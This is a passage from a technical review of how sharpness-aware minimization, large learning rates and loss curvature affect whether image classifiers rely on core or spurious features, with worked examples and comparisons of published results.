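ASAM comes close to the best learning rate on the two digit datasets but falls far behind on MNIST-CIFAR.

Barsbey and colleagues do not state which base learning rate they used with ASAM, but it was probably 0.001. ASAM with a tiny $\rho$ is almost the same as SGD, and the lowest accuracies with ASAM were close to ResNet18's lowest accuracies in the main experiments, where the learning rate started at 0.001. These were 68.7% with ASAM and 68.3% in the main experiments on Colored MNIST, 85.7% and 85.4% on Double MNIST, and 26.3% and 26.2% on MNIST-CIFAR.

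The learning-rate series in the table seems to come from a different set-up. Its lowest accuracies are 72.3%, 88.1% and 24.3%, close to those for L1 and L2 regularisation, while the series for batch size, momentum and focal loss start near the ASAM values. The main experiments are therefore probably a fairer comparison for ASAM:

| Dataset | Accuracy (%), learning rate in the main experiments | Accuracy (%), ASAM |
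|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 68.3–91.5 | 68.7–91.0 |
| Double MNIST | 85.4–95.6 | 85.7–95.8 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 26.2–47.5 | 26.3–34.1 |

In this comparison, ASAM matches large learning rates on the digit datasets and achieves a little over a third of their gain on MNIST-CIFAR. If the base rate was 0.001, a network can get most of the benefit on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST without large steps. A rate that small may also have limited how well the networks recognised CIFAR-10 objects, which would explain part of the gap on MNIST-CIFAR.

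ASAM does less well on the CSI. On Double MNIST, its CSI stayed between 0.467 and 0.488 at every value of $\rho$, although accuracy varied by ten points. In the main experiments, larger learning rates raised the CSI from 0.467 to 0.602. But the CSI is a poor way to compare different training methods. L2 regularisation gave a higher CSI than large learning rates on all three datasets, but higher accuracy on only one. L1 regularisation had the highest CSI on Double MNIST, 0.914, but its best accuracy, 95.9%, was about the same as ASAM's. ASAM may have improved core feature use without making individual neurons respond to single classes.

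Barsbey and colleagues do not report sharpness measurements for any of these networks, so it is unclear whether ASAM made their minima wider. Training for flatness does not guarantee it by every measure. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with SAM on CIFAR-10, and these networks were sharper than the baseline.

Tolerance to pruning is again a rough substitute. On MNIST-CIFAR, the most tolerant ASAM network kept an average of 77% of its accuracy after pruning, compared with 69% for the most tolerant network in the learning-rate series and 74% for the most tolerant in the main experiments. No ASAM network exceeded 34.1% accuracy there, so high tolerance again did not mean high core feature use. The comparison slightly favours weak networks, because a network reduced to guessing among ten classes would still keep 29% of an original accuracy of 34.1%, but only 21% of one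 of 47.5%.

### How SAM balances features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, propose an explanation for SAM's benefits that does not rely on flatness. They argue that SAM suppresses features the network has already learned well, which gives the network more opportunity to learn the others.

They use probing error to measure how well the representation captures a feature, such as the type of bird. They keep the trained representation fixed, train a new last layer on a small balanced dataset to predict the feature, and measure that layer's error on other balanced data. Of the two features, they call the one with the lower probing error after SGD "easy" and the other "hard".

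| Dataset | Easy feature | Hard feature | Error on easy feature (%), SGD → SAM | Error on hard feature (%), SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 10.9 → 8.7 | 20.9 → 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | bird | background | 11.7 → 7.8 | 21.8 → 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | digit | object | 0.1 → 0.1 | 12.7 → 10.2 |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | digit | clothing | 5.8 → 0.3 | 11.6 → 10.5 |

The values are averages over four random seeds. The researchers used a pretrained ResNet-18 for the photographs and trained small networks from scratch on CIFAR-MNIST, which has only two classes. They tuned the learning rate for both methods, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain SAM's improvement.

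The gain on the hard feature is clear for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST. For the other two datasets, it is small compared with the variation between seeds, and the easy feature improved more. SAM's representations were also somewhat better on DomainBed, a benchmark where the test images come from a different kind of source than the training images, such as sketches or clip art. For instance, when clip art was the new domain in the OfficeHome dataset, a new last layer reached 74.5% accuracy with SAM's representations and 71.6% with SGD's.

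A hard feature can be spurious rather than core. The networks for CelebA learned to predict hair colour, so gender was the spurious feature. (Barsbey and colleagues did the reverse, using gender as the label.) In Waterbirds, the hard feature was the background, which is also spurious. SAM improved the representation of both features in these datasets, which helps anyone who retrains the last layer on balanced data. This does not show that the original network relied less on the spurious feature because, as Springer and colleagues state, probing error does not measure how much a classifier relies on a feature.

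### The mechanism in a small model

To find out how SAM does this, Springer and colleagues built a task with two features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The easy one separates the two classes along a straight line, while the hard one places them on two intertwined spirals. Their network handles the features separately and adds the results:

$$f(x) = v_e\,\Phi_e(x) + v_h\,\Phi_h(x)$$

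Here $\Phi_e$ and $\Phi_h$ are the network's representations of the easy and hard features, and $v_e$ and $v_h$ are the last layer's weights. Both SGD and SAM predicted the labels perfectly, but SGD learned the spirals poorly. A simplified SAM that shifts only the last layer's weights in its first step learned the spirals well, and a larger $\rho$ helped more, up to a point.

For an example with label $y$, which is 1 or −1, the gradient for the weights $\theta$ of the earlier layers is

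$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -y\;\sigma(-yf)\;\big(v_e\nabla_\theta\Phi_e + v_h\nabla_\theta\Phi_h\big)$$

where $\sigma(-yf)$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This probability determines how much the example counts in the update. The weights $v_e$ and $v_h$ act like separate learning rates for the two features.

Suppose both weights are 1, the easy feature contributes 3 to the margin of a typical example, and the hard feature contributes 0.5. The quickest way to raise the loss is to reduce the last layer's weights, mainly the one for the easy feature. The table shows the result for $\rho = 0.5$.

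| | SGD | Simplified SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $(v_e, v_h)$ in the gradient | (1, 1) | (0.51, 0.92) |
| Probability of the wrong label | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Pull on the easy feature | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| Pull on the hard feature | 0.029 | 0.111 |

The pull on a feature is the probability of the wrong label times the feature's weight. SAM increases this pull almost fourfold for the hard feature but only about twofold for the easy one.

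SAM also increases the influence of some examples more than others, and most for those that the network classifies mainly by the easy feature. An example in the same batch with the contributions reversed, 0.5 from the easy feature and 3 from the hard one, would start with the same probability of error, but SAM would raise that probability only from 0.029 to 0.047.

Springer and colleagues imposed these changes on SGD to test whether they cause the improvement. They fixed the ratio of the two weights when computing the examples' influence, the features' learning rates, or both. Each change alone improved the representation of the spirals by a similar amount, and the two together worked as well as the simplified SAM. They also confirmed that, in ordinary networks, SAM spreads influence more evenly across the training examples of CelebA and Waterbirds. They could not check the effect on the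 features' learning rates, because these networks do not keep features in separate parts.

Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism for large learning rates, in which confident errors concentrate the loss on a few bias-conflicting examples. SAM instead spreads influence over more of the training set. Its mechanism also doesn't require bias-conflicting examples, since both features agreed on every training example in the spiral task and in CIFAR-MNIST. If both accounts are right, ASAM and large learning rates can reach similar accuracy on Colored MNIST for different reasons.

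### Does flatness play any part?

Wen and colleagues' examples suggested that SAM does more than minimise sharpness. The spiral task shows that training can give a network SAM's benefit without searching for flat regions, because SGD with fixed ratios never uses a nearby point with higher loss. But Springer and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so these networks may still have ended in wide minima.

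There is a reason to expect the two effects to occur together. For a single example with exponential loss, which is similar to cross-entropy once the example is correctly classified, Springer and colleagues derive that SAM multiplies the example's influence by about

$$e^{\,\rho\,\|\nabla f\|}$$

where $\|\nabla f\|$ measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. The same sensitivity appears in the curvature. With cross-entropy, the main part of an example's contribution to the trace of the Hessian is $p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. SAM therefore gives extra influence to the examples whose outputs are most sensitive to the weights, while its search for flatness tends to reduce the same sensitivity. Better features and a wider minimum could then both result from SAM, without the width improving the features.

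Batch size may matter here as well. In the spiral task, the simplified SAM helped less when batches were very large. Mirzaie and colleagues found a similar dependence on batch size for large learning rates.

### Fewer directions in the representation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) reports that SAM also lowers the rank of a network's representations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations. If a layer has 512 neurons but every image's activations are a combination of the same 50 patterns, the rank is 50.

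Standard training reduces the rank somewhat, and SAM reduces it much more. The effect appeared in ResNets, vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers (image networks built from fully connected layers) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. It also appeared in networks trained to match images with text.

A two-layer ReLU network shows how this can happen. For small $\rho$, SAM approximately minimises $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$. With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$ on a single example $x$, the second term adds the following change to the activation $h_k$ of each active neuron, before the ReLU:

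$$-\,\eta\rho\,\frac{|f-y|\,\|x\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|}\,h_k$$

Every active neuron thus loses the same fraction of its activation. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.2$, an error of 0.5, $\|x\| = 1$ and $\|\nabla f\| = 2$, each update removes 0.5% of the activation. Neurons that help to fit the label can regain what they lose, but others may fall to zero and switch off, which leaves fewer directions in the representation.

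A lower rank can be consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that SAM preserves more features. A last layer needs only one direction to read off a feature with two values, so a representation of rank 2 could capture both the bird and the background. Even a rank of 100 would not guarantee that both are captured well.

Rank also does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. On Colored MNIST, a network has to tell apart ten colours if it uses only colour and ten digits if it uses only shape, so its features could have equally low rank in both cases. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* reports that forcing features to have low rank did not improve generalisation on natural data. Low rank therefore looks more like a side effect of SAM than the reason it helps.

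### Equal sharpness at different learning rates

The ASAM results suggest that a large learning rate is not the only way to increase core feature use, but they do not show that wider minima cause the increase. SAM and ASAM also change which features and examples have the most influence, and an improvement could come from that instead. The weak result on MNIST-CIFAR is equally hard to interpret, because ASAM may not have widened the minima there.

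A comparison between networks with the same sharpness but different learning rates is missing. Because SAM lowers the stability limit, researchers could adjust $\rho$ so that networks trained with small learning rates end up about as sharp as those trained with large ones. They would have to measure sharpness at the end of training and compare networks with the same training loss.

If the networks trained with large steps still used core features more, width would not fully explain the advantage of large learning rates. If the networks trained with SAM used core features just as much, the result would be harder to interpret, because SAM's balancing of features could have made up for the smaller steps. To help separate this effect from width, another group could be trained with SGD at the small learning rate, with the examples weighted as SAM would weight them. If that group used core features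 just as much but remained in sharper minima, the weighting would be the better explanation.

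## How curvature in the weights relates to the learned representation

Sharpness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so it directly connects sharpness to the network's response to changes in the image, which core feature use depends on.

### From weights to inputs

Write the network as $f(x) = g(Wx)$, where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $g$ is everything after it. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the first layer's output, $Wx$. The chain rule then gives

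$$\nabla_W f = \delta\,x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x f = W^{\top}\delta$$

The first gradient has norm $\|\delta\|\|x\|$. The second has norm at most $\|W\|\|\delta\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Together they give

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

If small changes to the first layer's weights barely change the output, small changes to the image can't change it much either, unless the weights are large or the image's pixel values are small.

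Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this inequality to explain why flat minima might generalise well. If a network fits its training data perfectly under the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, the trace of the Hessian equals the average of $\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2$ over the training examples, where $w$ stands for all the weights. The inequality then becomes

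$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\text{Tr}(H)$$

Suppose SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 keeps the trace below $2/\eta = 20$, $\|W\|$ is 2, and the smallest norm of any training image is 10. The average squared input gradient is then at most 0.8, so shifting every training image by a distance of 0.1 would change the outputs by at most about 0.09 in root mean square.

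Ma and Ying measured the weight and input gradients in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST and a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. Solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, and SGD tended to find these solutions when the learning rate was large and the batches were small.

The guarantee for new data assumes that nearly every test example lies close to a training example. Colour-balanced test images meet this condition less well than ordinary ones. In Colored MNIST, only about 1,500 training images have the wrong colour for their digit, and they are spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour. A red four in the test set therefore has only about 17 red fours in the training set that it could be close to. If its nearest training example is a red seven instead, a smooth function may well misclassify it.

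### When the bound is loose

The inequality is an upper bound, and the factor in front of the trace can make it very loose. One case is the network with one hidden neuron, $f(x) = v\cdot\text{relu}(ux)$, trained on a single example with input 1 and label 1.

| $u$ | $v$ | Trace | Bound on squared input gradient | Actual squared input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 1 |
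| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function. The last two are equally sharp, but the bound is almost exact for one and useless for the other.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that this factor prevents the inequality from explaining the correlation that Ma and Ying measured, because the right-hand side could correlate positively or negatively with sharpness depending on the experiment. They derive more stable bounds, partly by considering the inputs to every layer instead of only the first, and extend them to sharpness measures that stay the same when layers are rescaled.

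They describe the result as compression, meaning the network squeezes nearby inputs together. Two of their measures use the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The local volumetric ratio, $\sqrt{\det(JJ^{\top})}$, is the factor by which the network scales a small volume of inputs. The maximum local sensitivity is the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If $J$ scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.1, the volumetric ratio is 0.2 and the sensitivity is 2.

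Chen and colleagues prove upper bounds on both measures using quantities based on sharpness. They report that the measures correlated consistently with their bounds in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and Transformers. The theory needs squared error, because confident predictions make the Hessian of cross-entropy misleading. They therefore used squared error to calculate sharpness for 181 pretrained vision Transformers, although these networks had been trained with cross-entropy.

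Chen and colleagues argue that sharpness measures compression instead of generalisation, which would explain why studies disagree about whether flat networks generalise better. But a network can compress either core features or other features, so the amount of compression doesn't determine which ones it relies on. Suppose one network scales differences in shape by 2 and differences in colour by 0.1, while another does the reverse. Both have a volumetric ratio of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 2, but only the first relies on shape.

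The bounds also constrain the penultimate layer less than the outputs. Chen and colleagues extend their analysis to inner layers, but note that it applies most naturally when there are more classes than features. ResNet18 has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer and only ten outputs on Colored MNIST, so at least 502 directions in the representation have no effect on the outputs. The loss doesn't depend on these directions, so its curvature can't limit how the representation varies along them. A network could be in a flat minimum and classify by shape while its representation still contains plenty of information about colour, much like the networks that Qiu and colleagues examined.

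### Which features does flatness favour?

The bound limits the strength of the network's response without determining which feature it responds to. A made-up example with two features shows that flatness can favour either one. Let the network be

$$f(x) = u_1v_1x_s + u_2v_2x_c$$

where the spurious feature $x_s$ is always 4 times the label, the core feature $x_c$ equals the label, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. Both features predict the label perfectly in training. The network fits the data if $4u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 = 1$. Call $p = 4u_1v_1$ the spurious share of the output, which leaves $1-p$ for the core feature.

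With the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, the sharpness at a solution is

$$16\,(u_1^2 + v_1^2) + (u_2^2 + v_2^2)$$

For a given spurious share $p$, the curvature is lowest when the two weights in each product are equal, which gives $8p + 2(1-p)$. At a learning rate of 0.5, the stability limit is 4, so gradient descent can stay only at solutions with a spurious share of at most one third. At a learning rate below 0.25, it could stay at a solution that uses only the spurious feature.

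This supports the idea that wide minima favour core features, but the result depends on feature size. If the core feature has size 4 and the spurious one has size 1, the same step size caps the core share at one third instead.

| Spurious share $p$ | Lowest sharpness, spurious feature larger | Lowest sharpness, core feature larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |

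Flatness in this model favours the smaller feature, whether it is core or spurious. If both have size 1, the lowest sharpness is 2 for every share, so flatness favours neither. In Double MNIST, the spurious digit is brighter, so flatness could plausibly favour the core digit. Reversing the brightness would be informative, although it would also change which digit is easier to learn.

The preference for the smaller feature also depends on the architecture. In the example, each feature has its own weights. If the network is still linear but every input connects to every hidden neuron, with first-layer weights $W$ and output weights $v$, the sharpness is $\|v\|^2\|x\|^2 + \|Wx\|^2$. Fitting the data requires $v^{\top}Wx = y$, so the sharpness is at least $2\|x\|$, or about 8.2 here. Solutions can reach this minimum whatever their spurious share. The preference therefore disappears when the features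 feed into the same hidden neurons, as pixels do in an ordinary network.

Low input sensitivity would instead favor the large feature, because relying on it alone requires an input gradient of 0.25, while relying on the small one requires a gradient of 1. In the version with separate weights, the flattest solution is therefore the most sensitive to its input. This doesn't contradict Ma and Ying's inequality, which assumes that every input connects to every neuron in the first layer.

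### What memorised exceptions might add

The two features in this example always agree, but in Colored MNIST the colour sometimes disagrees with the label. A network that classifies by colour therefore also has to memorise the exceptions, which might make its minimum sharper. The inequality suggests a way to estimate this effect, but the estimate is a conjecture.

Suppose the network outputs −1 for a red seven and 1 for a red four, and two such training images are a distance of 5 apart. Somewhere on the line between them, the input gradient must be at least $2/5 = 0.4$. With $\|W\| = 2$ and $\|x\| = 10$, the weight gradient at that point must be at least $0.4 \times 10/2 = 2$, and its square at least 4. If the squared gradient were typically 4 at the exceptions themselves, they would add only $0.025 \times 4 = 0.1$ to the trace, because the trace is an average over all examples and exceptions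 are only 2.5% of them. For the exceptions to add 20, their squared gradients would have to average 800.

A more serious problem is that a network that recognises shapes also has to separate the same two images, so it needs an input gradient of at least 0.4 somewhere between them. The steepest point could also lie midway between the images, where it has no direct effect on the training loss. Memorising might still require higher curvature if each exception needs its own finely tuned neurons, but the distances between images don't prove that it does. Wen and colleagues describe flat networks that only memorise, which is a reason for caution about this link.

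### Opposing signals

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) gives a clearer connection between curvature and features. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that small groups of training images that share a strong feature but have different labels account for much of the oscillation in training. For example, one group shows planes in front of a bright blue sky, and the opposing group shows birds and other objects in front of the same sky. Raising the score for "plane" whenever there is sky helps the first group and hurts the second, so the groups pull the weights in opposite directions. The researchers therefore call the shared feature an opposing signal. In the language of spurious features, the planes are bias-aligned and the other objects are bias-conflicting.

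To find such groups, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every image. At a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye into groups. The losses of paired groups oscillated in opposite directions. These oscillations grew and shrank over time, and they coincided with the spikes in the overall loss.

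They also measured the curvature of the loss on individual groups. For an image $x$ with Hessian $H(x)$, they calculated $v^{\top}H(x)v$, where $v$ is the sharpest direction of the full training loss. This curvature was consistently much larger for the groups with opposing signals than for random training images. They conclude that the sharpest directions of the loss are the ones that change how the network uses these signals. In the ResNet-18, the sharpest direction also lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer after the first few steps. Ma and Ying's inequality involves the same layer.

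A simplified model, which isn't from the paper, shows how a few images can have this much influence. Let $s$ be the strength of the network's activation in response to sky, and let $w$ be the weight that turns this activation into a score for "plane", so that an image with sky has a score of $ws$. If 2% of all images have sky and half of those are planes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss along $w$ is $0.02 \times s^2/4$ at $w = 0$, and the other 98% of images contribute nothing to it. With $s = 100$, the curvature is 50, which is above the stability limit of 40 for a learning rate of 0.05.

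### Sharp directions and unused features

Curvature can be high along a feature that the network does not use. Rosenfeld and Risteski show this in a two-layer linear network trained with squared error. A small fraction of the inputs contain a strong signal that is positive as often as negative, while the target depends only on the signal's size. The best linear prediction therefore ignores the signal.

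The network multiplies all its inputs by first-layer weights and then by a single output weight $c$. The curvature along the weights for the opposing signal is $\alpha c^2$, where $\alpha$ measures the signal's strength. Early in training, the network stops using this signal and the sharpness falls. It then learns the useful features, which requires $c$ to grow, and the sharpness rises again. If $\alpha$ is 100 and $c^2$ grows from 1 to 25, the curvature rises from 100 to 2,500, even though the network by then barely uses the signal.

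This could explain progressive sharpening: as the network amplifies useful information, it becomes more sensitive to any weight change that would bring an unhelpful signal back in. This also makes sharpness harder to use as a warning sign, because a sharp direction could belong to a spurious feature that the network relies on or to one that it has learned to suppress.

### How oscillation can weaken a feature

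Once the sharpness passes the stability limit, the weights oscillate along the direction that controls the use of the opposing signal. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that this oscillation weakens the signal. When the network relies too much on sky, the other objects dominate the gradient, which reduces that reliance. Barsbey and colleagues describe confident errors having a similar effect, but here the oscillation at the stability limit produces the errors.

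The model with two numbers shows why the pushes in the two directions don't cancel out. Suppose $w$ alternates between a high value $w_h$ and a low value $w_l$. Let $L(ws)$ be the part of the loss that depends on the score, with slope $L'$. Because $w$ returns to the same place every two steps, the slopes at the two points must be equal and opposite, $g$ and $-g$. The gradient for $s$ is $w$ times the slope, so over the two steps $s$ changes by about

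$$-\eta\,(w_h g - w_l g) = -\eta\,g\,(w_h - w_l) = -\eta^2 g^2 s$$

The activation therefore always shrinks, whichever of the two groups is larger. The rate depends on the squares of the learning rate and the slope. With very small steps, $w$ settles at the point where the slope is zero, and the shrinking stops. It also stops once $s$ is small enough for the curvature to fall below the stability limit, so oscillation limits the activation but does not reduce it to zero.

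Rosenfeld and Risteski tested the idea by feeding plain sky-coloured images through a ResNet-18 at different stages of training. The size of the network's representation of this colour grew quickly at first. Then the predicted probabilities started to swing, mainly towards and away from "plane", and the representation slowly shrank.

They also compared a VGG-11 trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with one trained at a rate at least 20 times smaller, which approximates gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The two runs behaved alike until the first reached its stability limit. The representation of the opposing signals then slowly shrank at the large learning rate, while it kept growing at the small one. The patterns were similar for several colours and for an image of grass, though the decline was less pronounced in VGG-11 than in ResNet-18. Full-batch Adam shrank these representations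 faster and soon stopped oscillating.

This is the most direct evidence that the stability limit affects how a network represents particular features. It is less clear that the network relies on those features less, because the next layer can make up for a smaller activation with a larger weight. A smaller activation reduces reliance on a feature only if other features take over. In the model with two numbers, if 75% of the images with sky are planes and no other feature is available, the best score $ws$ is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ whatever $s$ is, so halving $s$ doubles the best $w$.

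Rosenfeld and Risteski only suggest that reliance is reduced, and they prove their results only up to the point where oscillation begins. Their experiments used full-batch training, for which Mirzaie and colleagues found no such benefit from large learning rates. Both findings can be true if the activation shrinks while its influence on the output does not. Measuring accuracy on sky-balanced images in the same runs would show whether this happened.

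Opposing signals also need not be spurious. Wheels and headlights are an opposing signal for cars and trucks, although they are relevant to both classes. Large steps should limit the activations for wheels and sky in the same way. As in the example with two features, curvature depends on how strong a feature is, so it is linked to spurious features only to the extent that they are the strong ones. Barsbey and colleagues cite the contrast with gradient flow as a reason to expect that the learning rate controls how far networks discard features of this kind.

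### Large steps and sparse features

Large steps also reduce the number of features that respond to a given image. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) examined training schedules that start with a large learning rate and lower it later. During the first phase, the training loss often levels off. The longer this plateau lasts, the better the final network tends to be.

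Their explanation treats SGD as full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the labels. The variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss, so it shrinks as the network fits the data. On the plateau the loss stays high, and so does the noise. The noise in each weight is also proportional to how strongly the outputs depend on that weight.

Noise of this kind tends to shrink whatever it acts on. If a weight goes up by 10% at one step and down by 10% at another, it ends at $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ of its original value. After 1,000 such steps, half up and half down, less than 1% of the weight is left. With changes of 1%, about 95% would remain. The gradient pushes the weights that the network needs to fit the labels back up, while the rest keep shrinking. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove parts of this argument for simple models and state the general version as a conjecture.

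Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sparsity by the average share of neurons in a layer that are active on an image, counting neurons with nearly identical activations as one. In DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, the share in the last block was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% after training with large ones. On CIFAR-100, test error fell from 60% to 35% in the basic set-up. They say it is not yet known whether sparser features cause the lower error.

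Barsbey and colleagues found that unbiased accuracy and tolerance to pruning both improve at lower learning rates than activation sparsity does. This suggests that sparser activations do not explain the gain in accuracy. The ranges in their results also show that accuracy can change a great deal while the activations change little. The last column of the table gives activation compressibility, a measure related to sparsity that is higher when a small part of the activations accounts for most of their total size.

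| Dataset and network | Unbiased accuracy (%) | Activation compressibility |
|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 42.0–95.7 | 0.16–0.26 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 | 26.2–47.5 | 0.29–0.34 |
| Double MNIST, convolutional network | 84.0–94.6 | 0.24–0.77 |
| Colored MNIST, convolutional network | 88.2–91.5 | 0.37–0.64 |

In the first row, accuracy more than doubles while compressibility rises by only 0.1. In the last row, compressibility nearly doubles, but accuracy rises by about three points.

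The two studies measure different things, however. If several neurons merge into copies of one another, Andriushchenko and colleagues count fewer features, but the number of zero activations stays the same. Barsbey and colleagues' measures could miss such a change. Barsbey and colleagues' result therefore rules out zero activations as the reason for the early gains in accuracy, but fewer distinct features could still explain them.

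### Diagonal linear networks

The clearest theory of large steps and sparsity concerns diagonal linear networks, which are linear models with coefficients $\beta_j = u_jv_j$. The comparison of average-case and worst-case sharpness used these models, and the example with a spurious and a core feature was a diagonal linear network with two inputs. Researchers use these networks for sparse regression, where only a few of many inputs affect the label and there are too few training examples to determine the coefficients uniquely. They ask whether training finds the solution with the fewest non-zero coefficients.

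Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such networks with 200 inputs, of which 20 mattered, on 80 examples. They kept SGD at a large learning rate for 10%, 30% or 50% of training before lowering it. Longer periods gave sparser solutions and lower test loss, and all three did better than a small learning rate throughout. Full-batch gradient descent, which lacks the randomness of small batches, did not in general reach the sparsest solution even with large steps.

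*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) studies large steps for both gradient descent and SGD in these networks. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory on sparse regression as showing that large steps can systematically improve the solutions that SGD finds, but harm those of full-batch gradient descent.

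The stability limits suggest one possible reason. If, as a rough approximation, the inputs are uncorrelated and of size 1, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are $2|\beta_j|$ at a solution where the two weights in each pair are equal in size. The table shows the two solutions used earlier to illustrate adaptive sharpness, one that uses a single input and one that spreads the prediction over four.

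| Coefficients | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 4 |

Full-batch gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 1.5, this limit is 1.33, which excludes the sparse solution but allows the spread-out one. With very small batches, the trace must also be below $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.8, this limit is 2.5, which allows the sparse solution but excludes the spread-out one. Large steps therefore lead to flatter minima with both methods, but the relevant measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue for full batches and the trace for very small ones, and these two measures favour opposite solutions.

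This would fit the contrast that Mirzaie and colleagues found between SGD and full-batch training. It would also fit a result by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Andriushchenko and colleagues, that full-batch gradient descent with large steps can reach flat solutions that generalise badly. The match is loose because those experiments used deep networks, and real inputs are correlated and differ in strength.

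García Malaxechebarría and colleagues derive equations that predict both the error and the trace of the Hessian throughout SGD training of diagonal linear networks with many inputs, even at large learning rates. In some of their simulations, error rose sharply while curvature dropped markedly, much like a catapult. They use a fresh example at every step, so their networks cannot memorise, but the same equations could track both curvature and reliance on a particular input during training.

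Whether a preference for sparse solutions helps with spurious features depends on the exceptions, the training images in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. If colour matched the digit in every training image, the sparsest solution might well use colour alone, because colour is a simpler feature than shape. With 1,500 exceptions, a network that relies on colour needs further features to memorise them. Using shape is then the sparser solution if it takes fewer features than colour and memorisation together.
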